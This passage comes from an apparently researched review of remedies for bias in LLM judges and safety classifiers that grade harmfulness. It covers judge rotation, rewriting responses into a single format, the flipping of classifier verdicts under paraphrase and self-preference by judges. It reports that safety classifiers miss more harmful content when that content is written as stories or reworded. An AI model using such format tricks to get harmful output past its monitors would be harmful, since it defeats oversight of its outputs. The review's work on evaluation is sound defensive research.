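Neither benchmark has judges give a yes-or-no verdict on harm, although safety is one part of the MindEval score. The five judges were also the five models under evaluation, so some of the offsets reflect models scoring their own answers higher. Harmfulness judges could differ more or less than these did.

Zhu and colleagues put each judge's reactions to particular responses, such as a dislike of wordiness, into the leftover term and treat them as noise that rotation averages out. That is reasonable if wordy responses are scattered at random. But if one target model writes only stories, each judge's reaction to stories becomes part of that judge's offset for the model. Rotation then cancels the differences between judges but keeps the panel's average reaction. With the four classifiers that graded the story rewrites, the model's harmful rate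 would still be about 8 points too low.

Each response is also graded by only one judge. A topic with ten responses gets two grades from each of five judges, too few to average out much of any disagreement between judges about that topic. Shuffling the responses matters because, in a list sorted by topic, one judge could grade most of the responses to requests about weapons.

A panel that balances on one benchmark may not balance on another. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench and one of the harshest on MindEval. Before relying on rotation, an evaluator could have all the judges grade a small shared set from the new benchmark to measure their offsets and disagreements.

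### Rewriting responses into one format

If judges are lenient toward stories but not lists, an evaluator could have a language model turn every response into a plain list before grading. Soumik recommends this but did not test it. No published study appears to have tested it on harmfulness verdicts, so the evidence comes from related problems.

Two studies tried rewriting answers to reduce self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, and got opposite results. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used a third model to rewrite both answers in a shared style. This lowered Llama 3.1 8B's self-preference score from 18.7% to 7.2%, and Qwen2.5 7B's from 8.4% to 5.9%. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had the judge paraphrase the competing answer so that both answers would have the judge's style. The judges then chose their own wrong answers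 more often. Replacing just two words of the judge's answer with synonyms reduced self-preference.

In both studies, some bias remained after style was removed. Mahbub and Feng suggest that once style no longer distinguishes the answers, the judge picks the one it agrees with. The choice of model to rewrite the answers may also matter. A cautious evaluator would use one that is neither the judge nor a target model.

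Rewriting also can't help a judge that fails to understand the content. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) includes a test on 72 student solutions that a judge had misgraded by at least two points. After a model rewrote them in a standard format, the judge still misgraded 64 by at least two points.

#### When the rewrite changes the content

The main danger is that the rewrite changes how harmful the response is. A rewriter might drop a quantity, fill a gap in the instructions or soften the wording, and the judge would then grade a text that the target model never wrote. A rewriter trained to avoid harmful output might make such changes more often in the most harmful responses.

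Even a faithful paraphrase can change a safety classifier's verdict. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six classifiers on sets of paraphrases. Among responses that a classifier confidently called unsafe, between 36% and 75% had at least one paraphrase that it called safe. Under 1% of confidently safe responses had a paraphrase that it called unsafe. A neutral rewrite is one of many possible wordings, so it could add variation of its own while removing the effect of format.

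Some of those flips may have been justified, because the paraphrases did not always keep the original meaning. One in the paper turns "Don't let anyone in" into "Prevent any unauthorized access". The small language model that wrote the paraphrases also checked their meaning. On a set of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close enough in meaning, although a stricter confidence threshold raised this figure. Even responses that pass an automatic check can be graded differently. *D-Judge* (2026) uses pairs of responses that pass one but receive different harmfulness scores from Llama Guard.

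Checks by larger models can also miss a change of meaning when the surrounding text has been reworded. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, made one small change of meaning in each of 80 scientific passages, for example in how certain or how frequent something is. Four judges then assessed whether the meaning was preserved. They wrongly approved the change 23 to 60 percentage points more often when the text around the altered sentence had been reworded too. A short checklist of the claims to preserve cut false approvals by 24 to 76 percentage points. For harmful instructions, such a checklist could cover steps, quantities, materials and warnings.

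The HarmBench classifier missed 18 of the 50 harmful stories from Eiras and colleagues, but only 7 of the lists with the same content. A simple, direct test would be to turn the stories back into lists, have people confirm that the content is unchanged, and see whether the misses fall to about 7. Until someone runs this test, evaluators who rewrite responses should also grade the originals and have people read the cases where the verdicts differ.

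#### Training the judge on paraphrases

Pinneri and Louizos used the paraphrases to change the classifier instead of the response. They trained each classifier, without human labels, to give every paraphrase in a set the same score. Training toward the average score made classifiers more consistent, but partly by pushing all scores toward "safe", and accuracy fell. A target that usually leans toward the less safe scores reduced flips by 44% to 81%, and accuracy rose by one to three points for five of the six classifiers and stayed about the same for the other.

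The gains only partly carried over to styles absent from training, such as legal language and pirate talk. All six classifiers flipped their confident "unsafe" labels less often, but three flipped their confident "safe" labels more often. Pinneri and Louizos did not test lists or stories. An evaluator also can't retrain a judge whose weights are private.

### What each remedy can fix

The table includes calibration with human labels for comparison. "Untested" means that no study described here measured the effect.

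| Remedy | Overall severity | Judge-by-format interaction | Prompt wording | Poor discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content-only grading prompt | Little change in one test | Large reduction for one judge | Not fixed, as the copyright results show | No clear change on unaltered replies |
| Second pass that names the bias | Untested | Small gains in maths grading | Untested | Not a general fix |
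| Several grading prompts per judge | Averages out differences due to wording | Only if the prompts shift it in opposite directions | Reduces it | Little help |
| Jury with opposite biases | Moves to the panel average | Cancels opposite shifts, keeps shared ones | Only if jurors get different prompts | Helps if errors are independent |
| Rotating judges | Moves to the panel average at the cost of one judge | Same as a jury for overall rates | Not fixed | Not fixed for single verdicts |
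| Rewriting into one format | Not fixed | Plausible but untested for harm | Not fixed | Not fixed in maths grading |
| Training on paraphrases | Can make the judge more lenient | Mixed results on new styles | Untested | Small gain in accuracy |
| Calibration with human labels | Fixed for average rates | Fixed for average rates if each format has labels | Fixed only for the prompt used | Not fixed |
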